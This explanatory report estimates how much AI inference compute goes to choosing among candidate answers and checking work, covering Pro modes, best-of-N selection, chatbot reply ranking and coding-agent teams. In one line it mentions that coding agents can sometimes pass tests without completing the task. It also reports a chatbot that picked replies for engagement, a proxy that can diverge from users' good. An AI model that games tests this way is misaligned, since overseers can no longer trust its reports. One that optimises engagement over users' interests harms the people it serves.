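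In long conversations, the price gap could be much wider than sixfold. OpenAI charged 50 cents per million tokens for cached input on GPT-5.5 but offered no caching discount on GPT-5.5 Pro, so those tokens cost 60 times as much on Pro.

The first model in the line, o1-pro, cost even more. OpenAI's *o1-pro* lists it at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, and Willison paid 94 cents to have it draw a pelican riding a bicycle. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o1's pro mode worked either, as *Higher Reasoning* noted when the company introduced the mode at $200 a month.

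### Pro mode in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

Starting with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, OpenAI no longer gives Pro its own price per token. Developers instead choose an ordinary model and switch on pro mode. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that this mode applies "more model work" to a request and returns a single final answer. OpenAI charges for all the tokens used in that work at the model's standard rate. GPT-6 models have the same two modes, with standard as the default, and OpenAI lists only one set of prices for GPT-6 Astra.

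The new billing makes the extra work easier to measure, because a developer can send the same question in both modes and compare the token counts. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies, says in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pro* (2026) that a typical pro request costs several times as much as the same request in standard mode.

Even with an exact token count, you couldn't work out the number of samples, because longer reasoning also adds tokens. OpenRouter describes pro mode as "multi-pass reasoning", which could mean parallel attempts or successive ones. OpenAI mentioned parallel computation when describing GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, but doesn't in its description of pro mode. Based on those older products, it's reasonable to guess that pro mode still works in parallel.

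An OpenAI paper on a genomics benchmark of 129 tasks provides some evidence of what the extra work achieves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* compares the three GPT-5.6 models at their highest standard setting with their Pro versions. The output prices below are OpenAI's later rates for large business customers, per million tokens.

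| Model | Output price | Standard | Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 16.5% | 23.6% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12 | 23.3% | 28.5% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | 28.7% | 31.5% | 2.8 points |

Pro helped the weakest model most. For Sol, the gain is equivalent to fewer than four tasks.

A customer could also get a better result by moving up to a stronger model. Luna in pro mode did about as well as standard Terra, whose output tokens cost ten times as much, so on output costs alone Luna Pro is cheaper if it uses less than ten times as many tokens. Terra Pro nearly matched standard Sol, but the price difference between those models is much smaller, and Terra Pro saves money only if it uses less than 1.7 times as many tokens as Sol. If pro mode multiplies Terra's token use several times, as it does Sol's, standard Sol is the better buy. The Decoder points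 out that OpenAI's paper omits token counts for the Pro runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate which option costs less.

### Subscriptions and allowances

Most ChatGPT users can't select GPT-6 Pro. By late 2026, OpenAI offered it on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans but not to free users or Go and Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

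Even these subscribers have a weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro messages. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking when the allowance runs out. On the $100 plan, GPT-6 Pro shares its allowance with the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so subscribers can't get more messages by switching between them. OpenAI doesn't give the size of these allowances on either help page, but it does say that its Business Premium plan includes 50 Pro messages a week.

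OpenAI needs a limit because heavy use of Pro would be expensive. If a Pro answer uses 20,000 output tokens, it would cost $1 at Astra's list price of $50 per million, and 50 answers a week would cost more than $200 a month. Twenty thousand is a reasonable assumption, since standard Sol averaged about 33,200 tokens per task at its highest setting in the genomics tests.

OpenAI charges large business customers who pay by the token five times as much for GPT-6 Pro as for ordinary GPT-6. GPT-6 Pro runs on Astra, while ordinary GPT-6 in ChatGPT runs on Sol, a cheaper model. Astra costs the same $10 and $50 in OpenAI's coding tools, where it has no Pro label. The fivefold difference is therefore the price of a stronger model, and any extra work that Pro does adds to the number of tokens.

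In 2025, Google added Gemini Deep Think to its AI Ultra plan, which cost about $250 a month, and limited subscribers to a fixed number of prompts a day. Google said the model generates many ideas at once, then revises or combines them before answering. The same year, xAI sold Grok 4 Heavy through a $300-a-month plan and described it as several agents that work on a problem in parallel and compare their results.

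Both descriptions sound more like combining several attempts than choosing the best one, as best-of-N does. If Deep Think merges ideas from several attempts, its users pay for parallel computation but may not receive the highest-scoring of several finished answers. As with OpenAI, the subscription price doesn't show exactly what users are paying for, because it also covers other features and higher limits on other models.

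### How much GPT-5 Pro developers used

OpenRouter publishes token counts for each model on its platform. In mid-January 2026, its *OpenAI: GPT-5 Pro* (2025) listed 4.39 million prompt tokens, 1.94 million reasoning tokens and 255,000 answer tokens a day. At list prices, that usage came to about $330 a day across all of OpenRouter's customers.

Aigazine, a small news site, reported that OpenRouter's ten busiest models handled about 8.7 trillion tokens a week in early 2026, the nearest available figure for the platform. That is 1.2 trillion a day, so GPT-5 Pro's 6.6 million was about five tokens in every million. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different weeks and OpenRouter's volume rose sharply around February. But even if the platform had handled only a tenth as much in mid-January, the share would have been about five in 100,000.

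The token count for GPT-5 Pro may also leave out text from discarded answers. If the model wrote twelve tokens for each one OpenRouter reported, its share would still be about 60 in a million.

OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, as well as ChatGPT subscribers, who were the first customers for GPT-5 Pro and paid a flat fee for it. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they are probably quicker than most to drop an expensive one. By January, GPT-5 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, since GPT-5.2 had come out in December.

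Later Pro models may be used much more. An unofficial copy of OpenRouter's page for GPT-5.5 Pro, from late May 2026, puts that model at 5.69 billion tokens a week, over 100 times GPT-5 Pro's rate in January. If the copy is accurate, demand for a Pro model can grow quickly from a tiny base. That volume is still less than 0.1% of what the ten busiest models handled earlier in the year.

### Chatbots that ranked their replies

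Expensive subscriptions are not the only place where a system has chosen among several answers. Google built the method into LaMDA, a conversational model that Thoppilan, De Freitas, Hall and colleagues described in *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (2022). For each reply, LaMDA generated several candidates and removed any that it rated as unsafe. It then ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

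where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that people would describe the reply that way. Suppose "I don't know" gets 0.95 for sensible, 0.10 for specific and 0.05 for interesting. Its total is 3.0. A more informative reply with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50 gets 3.85 and wins, even though it is a little more likely to make no sense.

In 2023, Google released the chatbot Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA and let users open other drafts of an answer. After Google renamed Bard as Gemini, its public overview of the app still described drafting several versions of a response. So one of the largest free chatbots appears, for a time, to have generated more than one sample for ordinary requests.

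Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, also measured the commercial effect (Irvine, Boubert, Raina and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). Its chatbot, based on the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, wrote several candidate replies to each message, and a reward model chose the one to send.

The researchers took the reward model's labels from users' behaviour, such as whether a user continued the conversation after a reply, instead of paying people to grade replies. The reward model therefore predicted engagement, a proxy that can diverge from what is good for the user.

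Chai tested the system on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Selecting replies made the average conversation up to 70% longer, which the researchers equate with an increase of more than 30% in the share of users who came back. Longer conversations were partly to be expected, since the reward model picked replies it scored as likely to keep people talking. Retention is a more independent measure, and a 30% gain is very large for a company that depends on returning users.

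Extra replies were also cheap for Chai. Erdil calculates that a model with 8 billion weights can at best generate a million tokens for about one cent on a fully loaded chip. Four replies of 100 tokens each would then cost about 0.0004 cents, or 0.04 cents if the true cost were a hundred times higher. Each reply costs far more for a general assistant that runs on a much larger model.

The experiments date from early 2023, and Chai may choose replies differently now. They show that a small company could use best-of-N for a mass audience with the models and prices of that time, given a score that predicted something it could sell.

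### Do most consumers get one sample?

No provider publishes how many samples it draws per request, so the evidence that most consumer traffic gets a single sample is indirect, though it is fairly good for ChatGPT.

OpenAI documents parallel computation as a feature of its Pro models, which free, Go and Plus users can't select in ordinary chats. It advises developers to prefer standard mode for "routine, latency-sensitive, or high-volume work", which also describes everyday chat fairly well. OpenAI would have little reason to sell several samples as a premium feature if it already gave them to everyone. It also withdrew the router, which suggests that it is reluctant to make free users wait.

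Delivery is better evidence than price of whether a system draws several samples, because a chatbot that streams an answer as the model writes it can't have compared several finished answers first. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that safety classifiers sometimes pause a response for several seconds partway through, which fits a system that streams this way. GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't support streaming, but OpenAI lists GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro as supporting it, so a developer can't assume that any model that streams draws only one sample. A system could choose an answer first and then send it in pieces, though the user would notice the wait before the first word.

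The wait before an answer is harder to interpret when a model reasons first. During a minute of hidden thinking, the provider could run one chain of reasoning or four, and the user couldn't see the difference. Developers can see how many reasoning tokens OpenAI bills them for, but the old Pro prices suggest that billed tokens may not include everything a system generates. The evidence that answers are single samples is therefore strongest for instant answers and weaker for the thinking settings.

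Low prices don't rule out extra samples either. OpenAI serves free users with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it sells to businesses for $1.20 per million output tokens. At that rate a 500-token reply costs 0.06 cents, so OpenAI could afford a second one if it thought it worthwhile. But a second reply to every message from free users would add up to a large bill for text that nobody reads.

There is less evidence about companies other than OpenAI. Google's older description of Gemini suggests that it generated more than one sample per answer, and companion apps have had both cheap models and a commercial reason to rank replies. Most of OpenAI's instant chat traffic probably gets one sample, but we can only assume the same of the consumer market as a whole. Google's current practice could change that conclusion more than all the Pro subscriptions combined.

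## How agents turn generation into checking

A chatbot can stop as soon as it has written a reply. A coding agent also tests and revises its work, so it spends some of its computation on checking even when nobody has asked for several samples.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose the shopkeeper's website charges for delivery twice whenever a customer changes address at the checkout, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The table shows the whole job. The token counts are made up and include only what the models write.

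| Step | Tokens written | Narrow measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout code and plan a repair | 1,500 | no | no |
| Edit two files | 2,000 | no | no |
| Run the tests and read why one failed | 300 | no | yes |
| Rewrite part of the edit | 800 | no | no |
| Have a second model review the change | 1,000 | no | yes |
| Add a case the reviewer found missing | 300 | no | no |
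| Run the tests again, with no failures | 100 | no | yes |

The broad measure counts 1,400 of the 6,000 tokens (23%), while the narrow measure counts none because the agent worked on a single version throughout.

If the developer requests three separate attempts and keeps one, the narrow share rises from zero to 67%, not counting the cost of choosing among them. The broad share, which also includes the checks inside the kept attempt, reaches 74%.

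### Rereading the job at every step

Token counts understate the cost of the checks because at each step the model works from the whole record of the job so far, including files it has opened and test output it has read. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median input was 140,000 tokens.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol as $20 per million output tokens, $4 per million input tokens and 40 cents per million cached input tokens. Rereading 140,000 cached tokens therefore costs 5.6 cents. Writing the 100 tokens that start a test run adds 0.2 cents, and writing a 2,000-token edit adds 4 cents. The edit takes twenty times as many output tokens as the test run, but with rereading included it costs only 1.7 times as much.

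A separate reviewer can avoid most of this expense by starting with an empty context. If it needs only 15,000 tokens of code, reading them costs 6 cents the first time and 0.6 cents at each later step. Over ten steps, reading costs about 11 cents, compared with 56 cents for the original agent.

### Why agents have more room for checks than chat does

Coding agents often work in the background. In *OpenAI Codex*, written when OpenAI launched the agent, Willison (2025) described giving it a prompt and getting back a set of edits about 8 to 10 minutes later. A minute of review, or a second attempt run in parallel, would add little to that wait.

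Many programs also come with tests that programmers wrote for their own use, so the agent already has a verifier, though it can sometimes pass the tests without completing the task.

An agent's result is also usually worth more than a chat reply. In VentureBeat's bug-fixing test, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $2. If the delivery fault costs the shopkeeper $200 in refunds and lost customers, a second attempt covers its cost when it raises the chance of a correct repair by one percentage point.

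But most agents in ordinary use may do much smaller jobs. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. In those cases, the person does much of the checking.

### Cohere's teams of planners, builders and checkers

Samway and colleagues, most of them at Cohere Labs, used ProgramBench to test where extra agents are worth paying for. The benchmark has 200 programs that an agent must rebuild from scratch. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation but can't see its code. The score is the share of hidden tests that each rebuilt program passes, averaged over all 200.

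In a team, a lead agent divides the work among other agents, called workers, and combines their results. Each worker sees only its own assignment. In the main experiments, the lead and the workers all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

With minimal instructions, a lone agent scored 52.1% and a team whose lead waited for its workers scored 61.8%. When the researchers told the agents to plan, write the code and verify it in separate phases, the lone agent's score rose to 57.7% and the score of the team, which now used workers in every phase, rose to 63.1%. Teams cost roughly four to seven times as much as a lone agent with the same style of instructions, and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long.

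Better instructions gave the most improvement per dollar. With them, the lone agent gained 5.6 points for an extra 14 cents per program, partly by thoroughly checking its own work at the end. Adding a full team to those instructions gained another 5.4 points and cost $1.91.

Next, the researchers let the lead use workers in only one phase and do the rest itself. The ranges below cover two versions of each team, one where the lead waits for its workers and one where it keeps working.

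| Workers used for | Score | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lone agent) | 57.7% | $0.38 |
| Planning | 63.4–63.6% | $1.12–1.24 |
| Writing code | 59.3–59.6% | $0.78–0.84 |
| Verification | 59.1–60.0% | $1.07–1.15 |
| All three phases | 63.1–63.2% | $2.29–2.55 |

In the versions where the lead keeps working, the total cost for all 200 programs was $249 with workers only in planning and $510 with workers in every phase, according to the Japanese trade site @IT. The scores were almost the same.

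Separate verification workers were poor value in this experiment, adding about two points for about 70 cents per program, while planners added nearly six points for slightly more. The lone agent was already checking its own work, so the experiment measures the benefit of extra checkers, not of checking in general.

Planners did well because ProgramBench hides how the original program behaves. Each planner ran the original about seven times, so going from two planners to sixteen raised the number of runs from 15 to 109, and the lead had far more information before it wrote anything. Extra verifiers added little new information. The researchers gave a Sol lead between two and sixteen verifiers running on Luna, a much cheaper model. The score rose up to four verifiers, then fell by about a point as more were added, which could be chance. The lead also made the most corrections in response to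 the verifiers' reports when it had four.

Other tasks and models gave different results. On Commit0-Lite, where the agent receives the tests and an outline of the code, workers usually helped most by writing code. That set has only 16 tasks, and Sol already scored full marks on 12 of them. When Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the ProgramBench programs, it scored 53% to 54% with workers verifying, 52% with workers planning and 49% alone. But Opus called only about one planner for every two programs, and the researchers ran each version only once.

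The planners matter as much to the two measures as the verifiers do. Neither measure counts the planners' work, because they study the original program before any new code exists, yet this was the most useful work the teams did. The broad measure counts all the tokens that workers wrote in the verification-only teams, which made up between 41% and 49% of those teams' total. A provider whose token use multiplied because of agent teams might still not know how much of the increase went to checking.

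### Dividing a task and repeating it

Five agents can work on a program in two ways. In parallel sampling, each agent builds the whole program and the system delivers the best of the five. Alternatively, each agent builds one part and the lead joins the parts. The narrow measure counts four fifths of the work when the agents repeat the task, and none when they divide it.

Repeating a job helps when the same agent does well on one try and badly on the next. Dividing a job among agents helps when it is too large for one agent to explore, or keep in its context, in a single attempt. A system can do both, for instance by having two teams build the same program.

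Samway and colleagues compared their teams with one attempt by a lone agent, not with several. Their figures still allow an estimate, because they report that two attempts by the lone agent with the better instructions differed by 6.6 points per program on average. The better of two attempts beats their average by half the gap between them. Two attempts and a perfect choice would therefore score

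57.7 + 6.6 / 2 = 61.0%

for 76 cents per program. That is a higher score than the verification-only teams reached, at about 70% of their cost. Three attempts would cost $1.14 and score between 62% and 63%, if results scatter evenly around their average. Planning workers would still do slightly better for the same money.

No real system chooses perfectly, but ProgramBench comes with an unusually good verifier. A system could run the same commands on the original program and each rebuilt version, then keep the version whose output is closest to the original's. Customers who want a new program seldom have a working copy to compare against. Even so, the estimate suggests that anyone thinking of paying for verification workers should first try paying for a second attempt.

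### Cursor's swarm

Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, gave a much larger job to a swarm, a system of many agents working at once. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Cursor's Wilson Lin (July 2026), describes how the swarm rebuilt the database engine SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the source code, the tests or the internet.

Planner agents split the job into smaller and smaller pieces until a worker agent can do each one. Planners never write code and workers never plan, so neither needs the other's details in its context. Lin thinks this separation helps more than working in parallel.

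Reviewers then look for mistakes. Cursor tried giving one reviewer the worker's full transcript, another only the worker's output, and another only the code of the whole project. It also tried using different models as reviewers. None caught everything, but Lin reports that reviewers that missed different mistakes worked well together. That agrees with Hu and colleagues' tests, in which extra checks helped most when their errors had separate causes.

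Cursor tested four combinations of models, which correctly answered between 73% and 85% of the queries in SQLite's test collection after four hours. All four later reached 100%, at very different costs.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

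Cheap workers account for most of the difference in cost. The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run but $411 in the run with the Opus planner. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without pairing either with a cheaper model. Those runs cost $5,153 and $20,057, according to The Decoder, but Cursor graded them only informally.

Lin writes that "review is much cheaper than the work it audits" and suspects that review did a lot to keep quality up. Readers can't test either claim, because he splits costs only between planners and workers, with no figure for review, and describes no run without reviewers.

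The cost of review must also depend on which model does it. Opus 4.8 costs ten times as much per token as Composer 2.5. If Opus reviewed Composer's work, it would have to use less than a tenth as many tokens as Composer for the review to cost less than the work. In Cohere's study, the verifiers wrote almost as many tokens as the lead agent that planned and built the program, so their review was not much cheaper than the work.

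Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells agents and Composer is its own model. SpaceX, which makes Grok, recently bought Cursor's parent company, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. SQLite was also a favorable test for the models, since its code is public and they had probably seen it in training.

Not all discarded work should be counted. An earlier version of the swarm, running on Grok 4.5, saved 68,000 changes in two hours and produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents editing the same files. Much of that work was wasted because the agents got in each other's way. Neither measure should include it, since no verifier compared the versions and picked one.

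### Reviews and extra attempts for sale

Programmers can now buy checking separately from the code. In March 2026 Anthropic launched Code Review, which examines each pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes several agents that search for bugs in parallel and then check one another's findings to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

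Claude Code also has a command called /ultrareview, which a programmer runs by hand before adopting a substantial change. Anthropic says the service independently reproduces every bug before reporting it. Subscribers get three free reviews, then pay $5 to $25 per additional review, depending on the size of the change. Results arrive in 5 to 15 minutes, while the programmer keeps working.

These prices suggest that review isn't always a small extra cost. Opus 5.5 cost $3.22 per successful repair in VentureBeat's test, and a $15 review costs nearly five times that. This comparison may overstate the relative cost of review, because a pull request can be far larger than a single repair.

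The size of a change also affects the cost per issue found. In Anthropic's own projects, Code Review found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50. If a large review costs $25 and a small one $15, each issue costs about $3 to find in large changes and $30 in small ones. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as wrong, though they may have ignored some bad findings without marking them.

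OpenAI's version works through comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *Codex code review in GitHub*, a programmer can ask Codex in one comment to review a pull request and in another to fix what it found. The option to pay purely by the token doesn't cover these reviews, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. On OpenAI's forum, a customer complained in *Codex code review missing administration options* that one review had come to cost 25 credits.

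According to *GitHub Copilot Code Review used to be included*, by Codacy, which sells a competing product, GitHub charges separately for the model's tokens and for the machines that run its Copilot reviews. The broad measure mainly counts the tokens.

Some coding tools sell extra attempts instead. OpenAI added a feature it called best-of-N to Codex and offered it to Plus subscribers as well as customers on more expensive plans, according to its announcement, quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that starts one to four agents on the same task. Codex shows the programmer every result, and the programmer picks one.

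It makes more sense for the narrow measure to count the three answers that the programmer rejects, since OpenAI generated them only to offer a choice. Strictly speaking, they aren't undelivered candidates, because Codex delivers all four answers. The programmer chooses among them without the choice being made by a proxy score, so this use of best-of-N adds little Goodhart exposure.

In Mux, a tool from the company Coder, an agent compares the results instead of the programmer. Coder's *Best of N* explains that a user can ask for the best of five, for example, and a parent agent then reads all five results and puts together the strongest answer. The narrow measure counts the parent's reading and whatever parts of the five drafts the final answer doesn't use.

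Reading four sets of edits takes a programmer much longer than reading one. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, the blogger Zvi thinks it makes sense to run many agents when the work is valuable enough, but notes that dividing one's attention eventually becomes a problem. At the $5 per check assumed in the bug-fixing example, checking four attempts costs $20, more than twice the cost of generating them with Opus.

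### Do more agents keep helping?

If larger swarms of agents kept solving harder problems, customers would have a reason to keep buying more. In October 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI argued that swarms may be a new scaling law, a dependable way to get better results from more computing power. It compared them with OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that showed how much a model could achieve by reasoning for longer. Its main example was OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

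The newsletter also reported evidence against its own suggestion. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten produced most of the improvement. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but smaller groups caught up when given more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on Navier–Stokes. He gave most of the credit to the model and less than 10% to multi-agent work.

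The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much agents slow each other down. He uses a formula from economics in which n agents make progress n^λ times as fast as one, and he puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hundred agents would then finish 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use 4 to 10 times as much total computation. If the same range held for OpenAI's mathematics run, which took 88 hours, one agent would have needed one to six years.

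Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, accepts that swarms of agents are faster but doubts they can solve much harder problems. He reads the experiments as showing logarithmic returns at best, meaning each tenfold increase in agents adds the same gain as the one before. In some experiments, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. He admits there is less data than he would like.

Cohere's results look similar. The first two cheap planners raised the score by 1.9 points, and the next fourteen added only 2.2 more. Adding verifiers beyond four did not help further.

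Ord and Naam can both be right because they measure different things. Ord asks how much sooner a swarm finishes a job that one agent could eventually do, while Naam asks whether a swarm can do a job that one agent never could. In a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, teams of agents outscored lone agents that had plenty of time, and completed one task that no lone agent finished. This is some evidence against Naam, but it rests on a few examples, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which cites the paper.

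If Naam is right, swarms could still use a lot of computing power, because some customers will pay for speed alone. One of the largest published jobs is the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. According to The Decoder, 64 copies of Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines for it in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. When agents divide up a job like that, the narrow share stays close to zero however many agents there are. In a search for a proof, by contrast, thousands of agents may follow separate ideas, only one of which works. The abandoned ideas are then unfinished candidates, as in tree search, and could account for nearly the whole cost.

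## Estimating the share of inference compute

No provider or outside researcher appears to have published a direct measurement of how much deployed compute goes to selection and verification. An estimate has to combine the amount of compute each kind of traffic uses with the share of it that goes to discarded candidates and checks. Usage data and coding benchmarks help estimate some of these inputs, but the others are guesses.

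### From one request to the whole service

Let generating one candidate cost 1 and checking it cost v. A request with N candidates then costs N(1 + v), and the answer the user receives accounts for 1 of that. The selection and verification share of the request is

1 − 1 / (N(1 + v)).

Eight candidates with v = 0.1, which is about right for a small reward model, take 8.8 times the compute of a single answer, so the share is 89%. If a judge writes as much text as the candidate it checks, v is 1 and the share is 94%. Even with two candidates and a check that uses no compute, the share is 50%.

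The formula assumes that every candidate uses the same amount of compute and that the system processes the prompt separately for each one. On the full rack described earlier, eight candidates that shared one pass over the prompt used 3.3 times as much compute as a single answer. With scoring compute unchanged, this lowers the share from 89% to 76%.

To get from one request to a whole service, it's essential to keep requests and compute apart. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 requests of equal size and uses best-of-eight for ten of them, again with v = 0.1. The other 990 cost 990 and the ten cost 88, for a total of 1,078. Of this, 78 goes to discarded candidates and scoring, or about 7%. Multiplying 1% by 89% would give 0.9%, which is far too low because those ten requests use 8% of the compute. (If the candidates shared a prompt as on the full rack, the correct figure would be 3%.)

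Real requests also vary widely in size. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software faults and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code. If one request in 1,000 were an agent task like these and the rest were chats, the agents would use more than half of all tokens.

The share for the whole industry is therefore a weighted average,

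w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

where each w is the fraction of compute that one kind of traffic uses, and each s is the selection and verification share within that traffic.

### Five times as many tokens

The best-known evidence for the weights is the finding that AI agents use nearly five times as many tokens as people. It reached many readers through investors. The Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua took it from the head of research at the investment firm Grayscale, who had taken it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The Finance.ua article credits data from OpenAI, OpenRouter and Similarweb together, so a reader could easily think the figure covers AI use in general. The head of the research firm Futurum Group made that broader claim, writing that "AI is currently used by AI 5x more than it is used by humans."

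The data covers only OpenRouter, the marketplace for developers. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* traces the chart to Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, and notes that a16z is an investor in OpenRouter. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, averaged over seven days.

Walker's newer *Cache is Crucial* (OpenRouter, 2026) puts the ratio at about seven to one in the last week of September. Each month, OpenRouter classifies customers' API keys (the codes that identify an account's requests) as agentic, human or mixed, based on signals such as how often a key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Nobody checks whether a person is typing, so a script that sends slow, simple requests could count as human.

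The mixed keys also make the ratio uncertain. Walker's article for the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, gives 131 trillion tokens a week for agents, 18 trillion for people and 164 trillion in total, which leaves 15 trillion for mixed keys. The ratio of agent tokens to human tokens would be about four to one if all of those 15 trillion belonged to people, and about eight to one if they all belonged to agents.

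OpenRouter handled about 28 trillion tokens a week in mid-2026, or roughly 1% of global inference, according to its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, in SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*. It doesn't carry conversations in ChatGPT's own app, where much of the human use takes place, and it misses most of the large coding products. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a sample of June 2026 traffic from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. That sample alone contained 95 trillion tokens, while OpenRouter would have handled about 120 trillion in a month at Clark's rate.

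### What seven to one means in compute

Agents reread so much at every step that just under 90% of their tokens on OpenRouter in September were cached input and about 1% were output, including reasoning. Around 12% of people's tokens were output, and the majority were still new input.

A cached token needs much less work than a new one. By the standard approximation, given in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a model does about

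2 × active weights × tokens

operations, where the active weights are those it uses for each token. The tokens in this formula are the ones the model has to process, so cached input drops out. In OpenRouter's example of a typical agent, 87% of tokens are cached, which leaves 130,000 to process in every million. For people, at least 620,000 in every million need processing, if new input is at least half of the total. Seven million agent tokens therefore need about as much arithmetic as one million human tokens, or at most 1.5 times as much.

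This comparison favours agents a little too much, because the chips still have to read the cache from memory for every new token. List prices include some allowance for that. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million new input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and 20 cents per million cached tokens. At those prices, a million agent tokens cost 51 cents, and a million human tokens cost between $2.28 and $2.96, depending on how much of the input is new.

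| Basis of comparison | Agents' use for each unit of human use |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 7 |
| Cost at Claude Sonnet 5 prices | 1.2–1.6 |
| Cost at Claude Opus 5.5 prices | 1.0–1.3 |
| Arithmetic, ignoring cache reads | 0.9–1.5 |

Only the figure of seven comes from OpenRouter. The other rows follow from its token mix and prices, and they leave out the premium some providers charge for storing a prompt in the cache. In all of those rows, agents account for between half and three fifths of the combined total on OpenRouter, compared with seven eighths by token count.

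The table also assumes that agents and people use the same models. If agents use smaller ones, their share of compute is lower still. OnlyCFO lists agent steps and coding subtasks among the work that has moved to cheap models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26% of its spending, so tokens from other models cost customers over four times as much on average.

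Data from another marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway, show how much the price of a token can vary among one company's models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 27% of the gateway's OpenAI tokens in the first half of September and 71% of the spending. The cheaper Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens for a ninth of the money, so a token from Astra or Sol cost at least 18 times as much on average. Prices include profit margins, so the gap in compute is probably different, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

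### How much of an agent's work is checking

The broad measure also requires estimating how much of an agent's work is checking. Several teams have sorted the work of coding agents into categories, but each counted something different.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Steps spent on testing and verification | 17% |
| *LoLBench* | New input read during verification | 26% |
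| *LoLBench* | Output not spent on finding or editing code | 20% |
| *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks* | Tokens spent on running things | 38–51% |
| *Tokenomics* | Tokens spent on code review | 59% |

Bai and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's steps into five phases. Setup took 10% of steps, exploring the code took 30%, fixing it took 34%, and validation took 17%. A closing phase, which mixes final checks with cleanup and a summary, took 10%. Validation comes late in a job, when the model has a long context to read at each step, so its share of compute is probably above 17%.

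*LoLBench* (2026) covers bigger jobs, in which agents add whole features to large software projects. On average, an attempt used 1.6 million tokens of new input and 146,000 of output. Across 28 combinations of model and agent software, verification took 26% of the new input. That share was 24% while agents wrote their first version and 37% while they repaired a version that had failed a check, so harder tasks probably involve more checking. Finding the right code took 45% of the output, and editing it took 35%. The remaining 20% must include both planning and verification, so verification took less than 20% of the output.

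The two highest figures in the table include a lot of work that isn't checking. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that "execution" took 38% to 51% of tokens in three agents, but agents also run commands for reasons other than checking, such as to install a package or list the files in a folder.

*Tokenomics* (2026) describes a team of agents that includes a programmer and a reviewer. The code review phase used 59% of tokens across 30 tasks, but this includes the programmer's rewrites in response to comments. Under the broad measure, those rewrites count as ordinary generation.

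A reasonable middle estimate for checking's share of inference compute is 20%. An estimate of 10% would fit agents that run one quick test on small jobs, and 40% would fit teams with separate reviewers, such as Cohere's verification-only teams.

All of these figures come from benchmarks, where an agent works until it submits an answer. In ordinary use, people do more of the checking themselves, which would lower the share.

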